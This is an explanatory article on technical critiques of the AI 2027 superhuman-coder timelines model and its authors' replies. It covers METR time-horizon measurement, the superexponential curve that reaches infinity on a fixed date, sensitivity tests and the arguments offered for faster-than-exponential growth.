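# Technical critiques of the AI 2027 timelines model and the authors' replies

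## What the AI 2027 timelines model calculates

AI 2027 is a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over coding in early 2027, becomes superintelligent within the year and then automates the economy. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI, released it in April 2025. The scenario has two endings, and humanity survives in only one.

Five research supplements and a body of simulation code accompanied the story. The technical dispute concerns *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland, Jurkovic and FutureSearch, 2025), the supplement meant to show that 2027 was a plausible date. *Timelines Forecast* estimates when the leading AI company will first have a superhuman coder (SC), an AI that does any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. Using 5% of its computing budget, the company must be able to run thirty times as many copies of the AI as it has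 human research engineers, and each copy must finish coding tasks thirty times as fast as the best engineer. The definition covers programming experiments but not deciding which ones are worth running.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Nikola Jurkovic, then a part-time intern at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, each ran the model with their own settings. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed estimates from three professional forecasters. Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, who also co-wrote the scenario, presented its predictions to a wide public. *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, by a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal, is the most detailed critique. It works through the model's code, about 300 lines long, and redraws its curves. Peter Johnson, a commenter on LessWrong, had earlier sent suggestions that led Lifland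 to revise the model. The AI Futures Project had advertised a bounty for criticism and paid titotal and Johnson $500 each, according to its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The forecast extends a trend that METR published in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The paper measures an AI's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled human takes. An AI with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the AI usually finishes much sooner.

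To estimate horizons the researchers assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software and machine learning. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. A task of middling length, at 56 minutes, calls for a program that converts data files from one format to another, and an eight-hour one for a rewrite of a financial testing tool that makes it thirty times faster. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempted most of the tasks, more than 800 attempts in all, and the geometric mean of the successful times became the task's length. For 21 tasks the researchers had no human times and used their own estimates. Each AI then made about eight attempts at every task, and the team fitted this curve to its successes and failures:

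$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here *t* is the length of the task in human time, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Each AI has its own fitted values of *h* and β. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. β determines how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 0.8, and Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. AI 2027's forecasters use the 80% horizon.

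To estimate the trend, the researchers fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date. The 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, which is nearly twelve doublings in about six years. On the fitted line, it doubles every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubles at almost the same rate.

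On a logarithmic chart, equal vertical distances stand for equal multiplications. The step from one minute to two is as tall as the step from one month to two. A straight line climbs the same height in every month, so the quantity it tracks grows by the same factor in every month, and that is exponential growth. If the horizon is *H*₀ at the start and doubles every *T*₀ months, then after *t* months it is

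$$H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{\,t/T_0}$$

A line that bends upward on such a chart shows superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, while a line that flattens shows subexponential growth.

The individual points are much less certain than the slope. In January 2026 one of the paper's main authors, writing for METR, gave the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The same author warned that horizons differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work, and are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an AI to operate a computer by sight than for software tasks. Equal multiplications of the horizon also may not be equally hard for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AIs without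 assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost linearly elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. AI 2027's forecasters count progress in doublings starting at 15 minutes, which is within the range where difficulty hardly rises.

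### Extending the horizon to a superhuman coder

*Beyond The Last Horizon*, the AI Futures Project's introduction to its use of METR's data, says that "a nice straight line is a great place for a forecast to start." The simpler of the project's two models, the time-horizon-extension method, starts with such a line.

The model starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In METR's data, the horizon doubled about every 7 months over the whole period since 2019, every 3.5 months since the start of 2024 (based on few data points), and every 2.5 months on SWE-bench Verified, a separate benchmark of repairs to open-source software. Lifland and colleagues chose a median doubling time of 4.5 months because they considered the longer trend more robust but also gave weight to the recent speed-up.

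Each forecaster then chose the horizon on METR's tasks that an AI would need to count as a superhuman coder. Jurkovic chose about a month and a half of work. He reasoned that METR's human testers reach a horizon of only about 90 minutes when scored the same way as the AIs, so an AI might outperform people at much coding work long before its horizon reaches years. Lifland thought that an AI would need to handle six-month projects in a real company, then raised the figure to ten years on METR's scale. He argued that METR's tasks leave out difficulties of real work, such as poor feedback, and that the people who set its human times were neither the best available nor familiar with the code. In one METR experiment, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to fix the same problems.

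These choices determine the number of doublings. The model uses working time, with 2,000 hours to the year. Jurkovic's month and a half is about 250 hours, a thousand times the starting horizon, which takes about ten doublings. Lifland's ten years are 20,000 hours, or 80,000 times the start, which takes a little over sixteen. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, Jurkovic's horizon takes about 45 months to reach and Lifland's about 73.

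The doubling time need not stay constant. Both forecasters gave substantial probability to a superexponential case, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and a small probability to a subexponential case, in which each takes 10% more. In the superexponential case, reaching the two forecasters' requirements takes about 29 and 37 months. The requirements differ by a factor of eighty, but in this case that difference moves the date by only eight months, less than the shape of the curve does.

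The model then makes two smaller corrections. It adds a median of 4 months for cost and speed, because an AI might reach the required horizon while still being too slow or expensive to count as a superhuman coder. Lifland used past falls in the price of running AI models to estimate 6.9 months for an AI that starts level with humans on cost and speed, then cut this roughly in half because AIs were already cheaper and faster than people on METR's tasks. The model also subtracts a median of 1.2 months because METR tests publicly available models, and AI companies may have better ones in-house.

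### Months of progress and months on the calendar

The months counted so far measure progress at the 2024 pace. The authors expected AI to help with AI research, so that a calendar month would eventually bring more than a month of progress at that pace. Their simulation moves forward one day at a time, and the progress made each day grows as the superhuman coder gets nearer. The progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research advances with AI help than without it, starts at about 1.1 and ends at a median of 5.5 in Jurkovic's settings and 8.5 in Lifland's.

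The multiplier acts on better methods only. The authors took these to account for half of AI progress in 2024 and growing computing power for the other half, which AI help leaves unchanged in the simulation. At a multiplier of 8.5, the overall pace is therefore the average of 8.5 and 1, or 4.75 times that of 2024. The effect on the forecast is large. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland's original settings implied a median of roughly 60 months of progress still to make, but his median date for the superhuman coder lay only 28 months after publication. (Part of that compression came from an error in the code.)

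The group later called this measure of progress effective compute, which is the amount of training compute needed to match a given AI's performance using the training methods of a fixed reference date. If developers in 2027 train an AI with methods three times as efficient as those of 2025, its effective compute by 2025 standards is three times the compute they use.

The labels "exponential" and "superexponential" on the model's curves describe how the horizon grows relative to effective compute. In the exponential case, every doubling of the horizon requires multiplying effective compute by the same factor. As long as effective compute grows by a steady factor each year, as it roughly has recently, the horizon also doubles at regular intervals of time. Once AI speeds up research, effective compute grows faster and the doublings come closer together, even though the relation between the horizon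 and effective compute has not changed. A slowdown in spending on chips would spread them out again. titotal, who plotted horizons against dates, put "exponential" in quotation marks because the model's exponential curve also bends upward after the research speed-up. The authors accepted that the label could confuse readers, and in December 2025 they added to their write-up that it applies before any automation of AI research.

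### Random draws and the settings behind them

A single pass through these steps gives one date. To express their uncertainty, the forecasters gave most settings a range they thought 80% likely to contain the true value. The program runs the calculation many times, each time drawing new random values from lognormal distributions, in which half the median is about as likely as double the median and very large values are rare but possible. Each run also picks one of the three growth shapes according to the forecaster's probabilities. The published forecast is the distribution of the resulting dates.

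The table gives the April 2025 settings, with medians first and 80% ranges in brackets.

| Setting | Lifland | Jurkovic | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon at the start | 15 minutes, no range | 15 minutes, no range | Measured |
| Doubling time at the start | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | Judged, from measured trends |
| Horizon required for SC | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) | Judged |
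| Probability of exponential growth | 45% | 50% | Judged |
| Probability of superexponential growth | 45% | 40% | Judged |
| Probability of subexponential growth | 10% | 10% | Judged |
| Change per doubling if not exponential | 10%, no range | 10%, no range | Judged |
| Time added for cost and speed | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | Judged, from price trends |
| Lead of internal over public models | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | Judged |
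| Progress multiplier at SC | 8.5 (2.5 to 40) | 5.5 (2 to 20) | Judged |

Only the top row is a direct measurement. It is one of the few entries without a range, even though METR's individual points have wide error bars. Several other entries started from data, but a person chose the final number. In December 2025 the authors acknowledged in a disclaimer on the forecast that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

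### The benchmarks-and-gaps method

Lifland put significantly more weight on the second model. It starts when AIs saturate RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research engineering tasks, by scoring about as well as the best human would in eight hours. Each forecaster gave a date range for this. The horizon then grows until AIs can do well-specified projects of about a month, which takes a median of 18 months of progress in Lifland's settings. The forecasters then add delays for abilities such an AI might still lack: handling very large codebases, working from vague instructions without ready-made tests, managing several connected projects at once and specialising in a company's own work. They add further delays for cost, speed and anything they had not thought of. Lifland's medians for these delays add up to 24.5 months and FutureSearch's to about 62, which largely explains why FutureSearch's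 date is later. The research speed-up then shortens the total, as in the simpler model.

### The published dates

Lifland and colleagues published these medians and 80% ranges for the arrival of a superhuman coder. The last row gives each party's overall forecast, which also accounts for factors outside the models, such as geopolitics.

| Forecast (April 2025) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
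|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon-extension | August 2027 (October 2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps | December 2028 (December 2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Overall opinion | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

In the story, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, earlier than any dated median here. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but it was not their median. The two can differ widely in a lopsided distribution. A superhuman coder could hardly arrive much before 2026 but could arrive decades later, and those late possibilities make the median later without making any one late year likely. Lifland's benchmarks-and-gaps results peak in 2027 and have their median at the end of 2028. His time-horizon-extension results peak in 2026, with about a 55%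 chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo's overall median was 2028. Enough readers missed the distinction between the most likely year and the median that the group added a note explaining it to the AI 2027 website in November 2025.

### Chronology of the exchange

- April 2025: The AI Futures Project releases AI 2027 and the timelines model.
- By early May 2025: Peter Johnson comments on the model, and Lifland makes changes that Johnson suggested or inspired.
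- 8 June 2025: The updated model, dated 7 May, appears on the website. Lifland's medians move to February 2029 for time-horizon-extension and March 2030 for benchmarks-and-gaps.
- 19 June 2025: titotal publishes the critique, most of it written before the update. The authors first reply in a LessWrong comment.
- Late 2025: The AI Futures Project publishes its full reply, conceding some errors and rejecting most of the criticisms.
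- 31 December 2025: The group replaces the model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one did.
- 22 January 2026: METR publishes the staff note on the limits of time horizons.
- 10 February 2026: Thomas Kwa, lead author of the time-horizon paper, presents a version of the new model with only eight parameters in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).
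- Spring 2026: Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding moves forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

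## A growth curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date

Under the model's superexponential rule, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. At the median settings, this makes the horizon infinite after 45 months of progress, whether AIs start with a horizon of 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. Johnson raised this objection in spring 2025, and titotal later put it first in a list of the model's faults.

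### Adding up the doublings

Lifland and colleagues described the rule in a sentence and gave no equation, so titotal derived one. *T*₀ is the length of the first doubling, and *d*, the doubling factor, is the ratio of each doubling's length to the previous one's. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, *d* is 0.9. The first doubling takes *T*₀, the second *dT*₀, the third *d*²*T*₀ and so on. With a *T*₀ of 4.5 months, the first three take 4.5, 4.05 and 3.65 months. The tenth takes 1.7 months, the twentieth 18 days and the hundredth less than six minutes.

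The time needed for *n* doublings is the sum of their lengths:

$$t_n = T_0\,(1 + d + d^2 + \dots + d^{\,n-1})$$

This is a geometric series, in which each term is the same multiple of the term before. Multiplying both sides by *d* and subtracting the result from the original line cancels everything except the first and last terms, which leaves

$$t_n = T_0\,\frac{1-d^{\,n}}{1-d}$$

As *n* grows, *d*ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total time approaches *T*₀/(1 − *d*) and never passes it. At the model's settings, that limit is 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into those 45 months, so the curve reaches infinity at the end of them, at what mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. An exponential curve has no such point, because *n* doublings take *n* times *T*₀, which grows without limit.

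The limit depends only on *T*₀ and *d*. The starting horizon and the horizon required for a superhuman coder determine how many doublings the AI needs, but any number of doublings fits within the 45 months. titotal illustrated this with an AI that starts with a horizon of a nanosecond and has to reach a trillion years, which takes between 92 and 93 doublings. At a constant 4.5 months each, these would take about 35 years, but on the superexponential curve they finish roughly two hours before the 45 months are up.

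Johnson wrote that the curve goes to infinity within ten doublings, a thousandfold increase. It actually goes to infinity within ten times the initial doubling time. The tenth doubling ends after 29 months, when the horizon has grown from 15 minutes to 256 hours, and infinitely many more doublings follow in the remaining 16 months.

### The horizon in 2030

The formula above gives the time needed for a chosen number of doublings. To find the horizon at a chosen time, titotal rearranged it:

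$$H(t) = H_0\left(1 - \frac{(1-d)\,t}{T_0}\right)^{\ln 2/\ln d}$$

With the model's settings and *t* in months, this becomes 15 minutes × (1 − *t*/45)^(−6.58). After 4.5 months, the bracket is 0.9 and the horizon has doubled to 30 minutes, as expected. As *t* approaches 45, the bracket approaches zero, and because the exponent is negative, the horizon grows without limit.

After 45 months the bracket is negative. January 2030 is 57 months after the model's publication in April 2025, so the bracket is about −0.27. A negative number raised to the power −6.58 has no real value, much as −1 has no real square root. titotal used an online calculator to compute the horizon in 2030 and got "-2542 - 11372i", a complex number, which cannot be the length of a task.

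The simulation never produces such a result. Its code uses the formula for *tₙ*, which has a finite answer for any finite number of doublings, and it stops when the AI reaches the required horizon. The complex number therefore illustrates the singularity and is not a bug. titotal accepted that a formula can break down eventually and still be a fair approximation over a short period, but wanted evidence for choosing this particular curve over the many other superexponential curves.

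The 45 months are months of progress at the 2024 pace. Counted from April 2025, they end in January 2029, but the model's research speed-up makes that date earlier. titotal also noticed that the code seemed to use the computer's current date as its starting point. If so, running the code a month later would make the curve reach infinity a month later.

### How little the requirement matters

Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed more about the required horizon than about any other setting. The table shows how long an AI that starts with a 15-minute horizon takes to reach various required horizons, assuming a *T*₀ of 4.5 months and no research speed-up.

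| Required 80% horizon | Doublings | Exponential | Superexponential (*d* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (low end of Jurkovic's range) | 6 | 27 months | 21 months |
| 250 hours (Jurkovic's median) | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 20,000 hours (Lifland's median, 10 years) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,200 years (high end of Lifland's range) | 23.2 | 104 months | 41 months |
| 1 trillion years | 52.8 | 238 months | 45 months |

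The superexponential times come from the formula for *tₙ*. Reaching Jurkovic's median takes 45 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 29 months, and reaching Lifland's takes 45 × (1 − 0.9^16.3), or about 37 months.

Raising the requirement from 10 years to 1,200 years adds 31 months to the exponential case but only 4 to the superexponential one. Lifland expected something like this in the original forecast, which he produced with colleagues. He wrote that he would have liked to give very long requirements more probability, but that the trend would probably be strongly superexponential once horizons reached years.

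In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode with Lifland, the interviewer suggested that multiplying the requirement by a thousand would add only seconds once the curve was nearly vertical. Lifland broadly agreed but said it depended on how strong the superexponential growth was. At the original settings, a thousandfold rise adds about 10 months to Jurkovic's date and 5 to Lifland's, because neither requirement lies on the nearly vertical part of the curve.

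### The settings that fix the date

The next table shows how the date when the curve reaches infinity changes with the doubling factor and the initial doubling time, *T*₀. The values of 2.5 and 9 months are the ends of the authors' 80% range for *T*₀. The last two columns give the time to reach each forecaster's median requirement when *T*₀ is 4.5 months. All figures are in months and leave out the research speed-up.

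| *d* | Infinity if *T*₀ = 2.5 | Infinity if *T*₀ = 4.5 | Infinity if *T*₀ = 9 | Jurkovic's requirement | Lifland's requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12.5 | 22.5 | 45 | 20 | 22 |
| 0.85 | 17 | 30 | 60 | 24 | 28 |
| 0.9 | 25 | 45 | 90 | 29 | 37 |
| 0.92 | 31 | 56 | 112.5 | 32 | 42 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 90 | 180 | 36 | 51 |
| 1 (exponential) | never | never | never | 45 | 73 |

The wait until the curve reaches infinity is proportional to *T*₀ and inversely proportional to the cut per doubling, so doubling *T*₀ or halving the cut from 10% to 5% doubles the wait. The AXRP interviewer asked Lifland why the curve should go to infinity in 2027 rather than, say, 2053. With a *T*₀ of 4.5 months, changing the cut from 10% to about 1.4% per doubling would move the infinite date to January 2053. Lifland replied that the difficulty of setting the curve's shape was perhaps the biggest limitation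 of forecasting from time horizons. He had relied on his intuitions about how hard different jumps in horizon are, with a little weight on fitting past data.

The April 2025 model had no range for either the doubling factor or the starting horizon. The settings Johnson posted when discussing the code include a range for the rate of superexponential growth, but a label marks it as unused. titotal thought it was indefensible to omit a range for one of the most influential numbers in the model.

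The table supports titotal on the infinite date, but the arrival of the superhuman coder depends less on the doubling factor. Changing *d* from 0.9 to 0.95 moves the infinite date by 45 months and Jurkovic's date by only 7, because the curve meets his requirement well before it turns vertical. The choice of 0.9 as the centre also matters more than the missing range around it, since a range centred on 0.9 makes some runs earlier and others later, and much of the effect on the median cancels out. When Lifland added such a range in May 2025, the medians of both models moved later by one month, according to Lifland and colleagues.

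The missing range for the starting horizon matters even less. The AI Futures Project replied to titotal that including one was reasonable but would not change the result much, and the formula supports this. If the true horizon in early 2025 was 7.5 minutes, half the published figure, and *T*₀ stays the same, Jurkovic's date moves later by less than two months in the superexponential case and by 4.5 months in the exponential case.

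### Runs that start at 15 nanoseconds

Johnson reran the model with much smaller starting horizons. The most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder stayed around 2027 or 2028, while the medians ranged from 2027 to 2035. titotal credits a similar test to a Reddit user called mambo-12345, who cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, a factor of sixty billion, and got a most likely date of mid-2026 and a median of 2035. The two results may be versions of the same test, because Johnson's latest median was also 2035 and the commenters who discussed Johnson's graph mentioned a 15-nanosecond start.

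The peak stays in place because most of the early dates come from superexponential runs, which have a ceiling of ten times *T*₀. Over the authors' 80% range for *T*₀, that ceiling is 25 to 90 months before the research speed-up lowers it. Exponential runs have no ceiling, so their dates spread far into the future.

A simplified calculation using Lifland's probabilities and his range for *T*₀ shows how strong the effect is. It holds the requirement at ten years and leaves out the research speed-up and the small corrections for cost and company secrecy. With a starting horizon of 15 minutes, one run in ten finishes within about 26 months, one in four within 38 and half within 60. Superexponential runs make up more than 90% of the earliest tenth and about 70% of the earlier half. With a starting horizon of practically zero, the exponential runs take too long to produce early dates, but the superexponential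 runs, which are 45% of the total, still produce them. One run in ten finishes within about 32 months and one in four within 51.

Unlike the peak, the median shifts in such an extreme test, because superexponential runs fill only the first 45% of the distribution. The last few percentage points before the median come from the fastest of the other runs, which a tiny starting horizon delays by years. This is why the median in mambo-12345's test moved to 2035 while the peak stayed in 2026. Johnson's opening claim that the model was almost entirely insensitive to current ability was therefore right about the peak and the early dates, but too strong for the median under extreme changes.

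In his first defence, Lifland wrote that medians of 2027 and 2035 seemed to him very different results. He thought it reasonable for the forecasts' peaks to coincide, because he expected investment and the number of researchers to grow more slowly from about 2029, making later years less likely. He also found similar early dates reasonable as long as superexponential growth was possible. Another commenter objected that an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon should not have a 10% chance of leading to a superhuman coder within a year, but added that a model might be poor at the extremes of its distribution and still have a sensible median.

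Johnson replied that the median was the real problem, and isolated the superexponential runs to show why. Among those runs, Johnson found hardly any difference in the dates between starting horizons of 15 milliseconds and 4 hours, a factor of about a million. The formula does give a small difference. Before any research speed-up, reaching Lifland's ten-year requirement takes about 33 months from a 4-hour start and 43 from a 15-millisecond start, compared with 55 and 145 months on an exponential curve.

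Johnson then removed the research speed-up and held the doubling time at about 4 months, so that no superexponential run could need more than about 40 months of horizon growth. The required horizon in these runs still varied from a month to 1,200 years. Lifland at first agreed that the shape of the resulting graph looked wrong, then said the graph confused him and asked what code had produced it.

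He changed his mind on the main point. He accepted that the model behaved unreasonably when the starting horizon was very low, and he called its version of superexponential growth crude. He thought the authors had in effect chosen the superexponential settings for the early 2025 horizon. If AIs had been much less capable at the start, he would have thought rapid superexponential growth much less likely, but the program used the same 45% probability whatever horizon the user entered.

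### Making the chance of superexponential growth depend on the horizon

Lifland's May 2025 update let superexponential growth begin later in a run, with a probability that rises as the horizon grows. In the time-horizon-extension model, a quarter of the runs are now superexponential from the start. Others begin with a constant doubling time and switch later. Lifland and colleagues report that this change moved the model's median five months later.

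If the switch is delayed, a shorter starting horizon makes the curve reach infinity later. The horizon first has to grow to the switch point through doublings of constant length, and reaching infinity from there takes another *T*₀/(1 − *d*). titotal plotted a case in which the switch comes at 0.045 months of work, or about 7 hours. Getting there from 15 minutes takes nearly five doublings, or about 22 months at 4.5 months each, so the curve reaches infinity after 67 months instead of 45.

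The update did not make this adjustment automatic. The list of switching points begins at the current horizon, and Lifland and colleagues tell users who want a lower starting horizon to extend the list themselves. Someone who repeated the nanosecond test without extending it would still start a quarter of the runs on the curve that reaches infinity.

### Moving the curve together with its starting point

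The AI Futures Project gave a different answer in its full reply in late 2025. It derived the same geometric series and agreed that the date on which the curve reaches infinity does not depend on the present horizon. It granted that this looks like a bad sign on the surface, but argued that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the initial doubling time.

The premise is that how easy a doubling is depends on the AI's ability, not on the date. If an AI with a 15-minute horizon needs 4.5 months for its next doubling, then on a superexponential curve an AI with a shorter horizon must have needed longer. Keeping the 4.5 months while cutting the horizon to nanoseconds therefore pairs a very weak AI with the growth rate of a much stronger one. The authors illustrate this with a future AI. At a horizon of 100 years, the doubling time would be much shorter than it is today (about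 17 days with the original settings), and it would make no sense to start a forecast with that doubling time and a 15-minute horizon.

The repair moves the curve along the time axis so that it still passes through the same doubling time at 15 minutes. Each halving of the starting horizon then divides *T*₀ by 0.9, which lengthens it by a ninth. If the start is *k* doublings below 15 minutes, the adjusted doubling time is

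$$T_0' = \frac{T_0}{d^{\,k}}$$

The AI Futures Project started its example curve at 1 millisecond, with a doubling time of 5 months at 15 minutes. The original model's doubling time was 4.5 months. Going from 1 millisecond to 15 minutes takes 19.8 doublings, so with the original figure the first doubling takes 4.5 / 0.9^19.8, or about 36 months. The curve reaches infinity ten times as long after the start, at about 30 years. The table applies the same rule to other starting points.

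| Starting horizon | Doublings below 15 minutes | Adjusted *T*₀ | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0 | 4.5 months | 3.75 years |
| 1 second | 9.8 | 13 months | 10.5 years |
| 1 millisecond | 19.8 | 36 months | 30 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | 35.8 | 16 years | 163 years |

This adjustment removes the absurd result, since an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would then take more than 150 years to reach an infinite horizon instead of less than four. The tests by Johnson and mambo-12345 still correctly describe the April code, in which the starting horizon and doubling time are separate inputs, but they do not refute the idea that doublings get easier as AIs become more capable. The AI Futures Project also noted that it is unclear what a 1-millisecond horizon would mean, and a model may reasonably fail where its inputs have no clear meaning.

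However, the adjustment conflicts with the May update. In the update, every doubling takes the same time until growth becomes superexponential. If a user extends that early phase down to 1 millisecond, the AI needs 19.8 doublings of 4.5 months, or about 7 years, to reach 15 minutes. On the shifted curve, it needs about 26 years. The two repairs therefore imply different rates of improvement for weaker AIs, which can be checked against the record of past models.

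The reply also leaves the published forecast unchanged. Starting from a 15-minute horizon, the shifted curve is identical to the original, with a first doubling that takes 4.5 months and infinity 45 months away. The reply also doesn't address how little the required horizon matters, since raising Lifland's requirement from 10 years to 1,200 years still adds only 4 months. The dates still depend on *T*₀ and on *d*, for which the authors had no direct measurement.

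The AI Futures Project said that it had spent little time comparing functions before publication and had chosen a simple one. The authors had conceptual reasons for expecting some kind of superexponential growth, but these do not specifically support a constant cut of 10%. Lifland later estimated how much easier long doublings are than short ones, without looking at what his answers implied for *d*. Comparing the step from 1 to 4 hours with the step from 1 to 4 weeks implied a factor of about 0.93, while comparing 1 to 4 weeks with 1 to 4 years implied about 0.7. No constant factor matches both, and he concluded that the function was too aggressive at short horizons relative to long ones. Applied from 15 minutes onwards with a *T*₀ of 4.5 months, a factor of 0.93 would make the curve reach infinity after 64 months, and a factor of 0.7 after 15 months.

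## The reasons given for faster-than-exponential growth

The April 2025 model gave superexponential growth a probability of 40% or 45%, depending on the forecaster, before counting any help from AI with research. The authors therefore needed a reason, other than better AIs speeding up work on their successors, why each doubling of the horizon should take less effective compute than the last.

### Kokotajlo's comment on METR's paper

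Kokotajlo gave two reasons in a March 2025 LessWrong comment on METR's time-horizon paper. He expected each doubling of the time horizon to take about 10% less time than the one before. He and Lifland had estimated from rough calculations that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do whatever human professionals can, would arrive in 2028.

He asked readers to imagine an AI that almost always completes tasks that take a professional 10 years. He thought it would be odd if this AI failed at 160-year tasks and needed four more doublings, perhaps over two more years, to manage them. He argued that at some point an AI must jump from completing long tasks to completing tasks of any length.

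Kokotajlo also argued that if AIs learn skills at a constant rate, their horizons should grow faster as they get longer. An AI that can do tasks only up to a certain length must lack some skill that longer tasks require. Moving from six-minute to hour-long tasks requires many new skills, but moving from one-day to ten-day tasks requires few. He guessed that beyond around a few years, longer tasks require no new skills.

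Other commenters questioned the constant rate. They argued that skills for long projects may take longer to learn, because examples are scarcer and each contains more material. They also argued that skills come in degrees, so an AI might improve steadily at all of them without ever acquiring a missing one. One of the METR paper's authors broadly agreed with Kokotajlo, but said the team left out a superexponential forecast because it would depend too much on prior beliefs, such as whether each doubling is 10% or 20% faster.

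The discussion made Kokotajlo less confident in the argument from tasks of any length. He accepted that if a horizon measures what an AI can do at all, rather than what it can do as well as people, the horizon could grow smoothly for a billion years and never become infinite. He put more weight on the intuition that extending the horizon from 1 to 10 hours is harder than extending it from 1 to 10 years.

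### The four arguments in the April forecast

Lifland and colleagues gave four arguments for superexponential growth, two in their table of settings and two in footnotes, and titotal objected to all four.

One argument, given in a footnote, was that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training. GPT-4 reportedly came out seven months after its main training run, and Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, one month after. titotal replied that the shorter waits make past growth look faster than it was. Suppose two models came out 24 months apart, the first after a seven-month wait and the second after a one-month wait. Their developers finished training them 30 months apart, so the gain in ability took 30 months, not 24. If the waits shrank only recently, correcting for them would also remove part of the recent speed-up. Lifland agreed to drop the argument.

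The main conceptual argument was that, for people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. A working month is about 20 working days, or 4.3 doublings of a day. At 10% per doubling, the monthly step should therefore take 0.9^4.3, or 63%, of the effort of the daily one. (titotal described this as 60% easier, but it is 37% easier.)

titotal doubted that the longer step is easier even for people. An amateur can often finish a week's job by following tutorials and copying code, but a year's job calls for someone with years of experience. The difference may be larger for AIs, which learn from huge amounts of data and have far more examples of short tasks to learn from. Lifland and colleagues had similar doubts. They noted that AIs had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning, and that each longer horizon might require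 a lot of training on tasks of that length.

titotal wanted a measurement to support the claim. Nguyen and Fithian's later analysis comes closest, and it does not help the authors, because beyond 30 minutes each doubling adds about as much difficulty as the one before. However, METR's tasks take people 30 hours at most, and the authors' argument is strongest for much longer ones.

The third argument was the faster trend since 2024. The write-up suggested that the trend had sped up because companies had scaled up training for agency, the ability to carry out tasks with many steps. titotal answered that this could just as well have moved AIs onto a faster exponential trend. METR had also warned in its paper that agency training might be a one-time boost. The AI Futures Project later agreed that the recent trend was not strong evidence and said it relied more on conceptual arguments.

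One later data point, GPT-5, shows how hard the recent trend is to estimate. Released on 7 August 2025, it had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes, 0.79 doublings above the timelines model's starting point. Counting from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, the AI Futures Project got a doubling time of about 7 months, in line with the long-run trend. Counting from the timelines model's publication at the start of April, it got about 4 months. The second figure is based on an interval of 3.2 months, but the actual interval was 4.2 months, which gives a doubling time of 5.3 months.

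In the remaining footnote, Lifland and colleagues suggested that AGI might have an infinite horizon, but they doubted it. METR scores an AI on whether it completes a task, not on whether it does better than people. If the AI's success rate keeps falling as tasks get longer, it will eventually drop below 80%, so the horizon is finite. METR's human testers show the same decline. Lifland and colleagues thought extremely long horizons would still lend some support to superexponential growth, but they were unsure how much this mattered in the range they were forecasting. titotal noted that the infinite-horizon argument was the only one given for a curve that reaches infinity, and that the authors were unwilling to endorse it.

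### Human time and intrinsic difficulty

By late 2025 the AI Futures Project was willing to argue, in its full reply, that a sufficiently capable AI would probably have an infinite time horizon. titotal had taken an infinite horizon to mean the ability to do a task that would take a person an infinite amount of time. On the group's definition, it means only that the AI's success rate stays above 80% however long the task is.

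The AI Futures Project traced much of the disagreement to two ideas of what a horizon measures. The group uses a human-relative sense, in which a task's length is the time skilled people take to complete it. Others take length to measure intrinsic difficulty, such as the number of steps. An AI that can do everything people can do has an infinite horizon in the human-relative sense, even though some tasks will always be too difficult for it.

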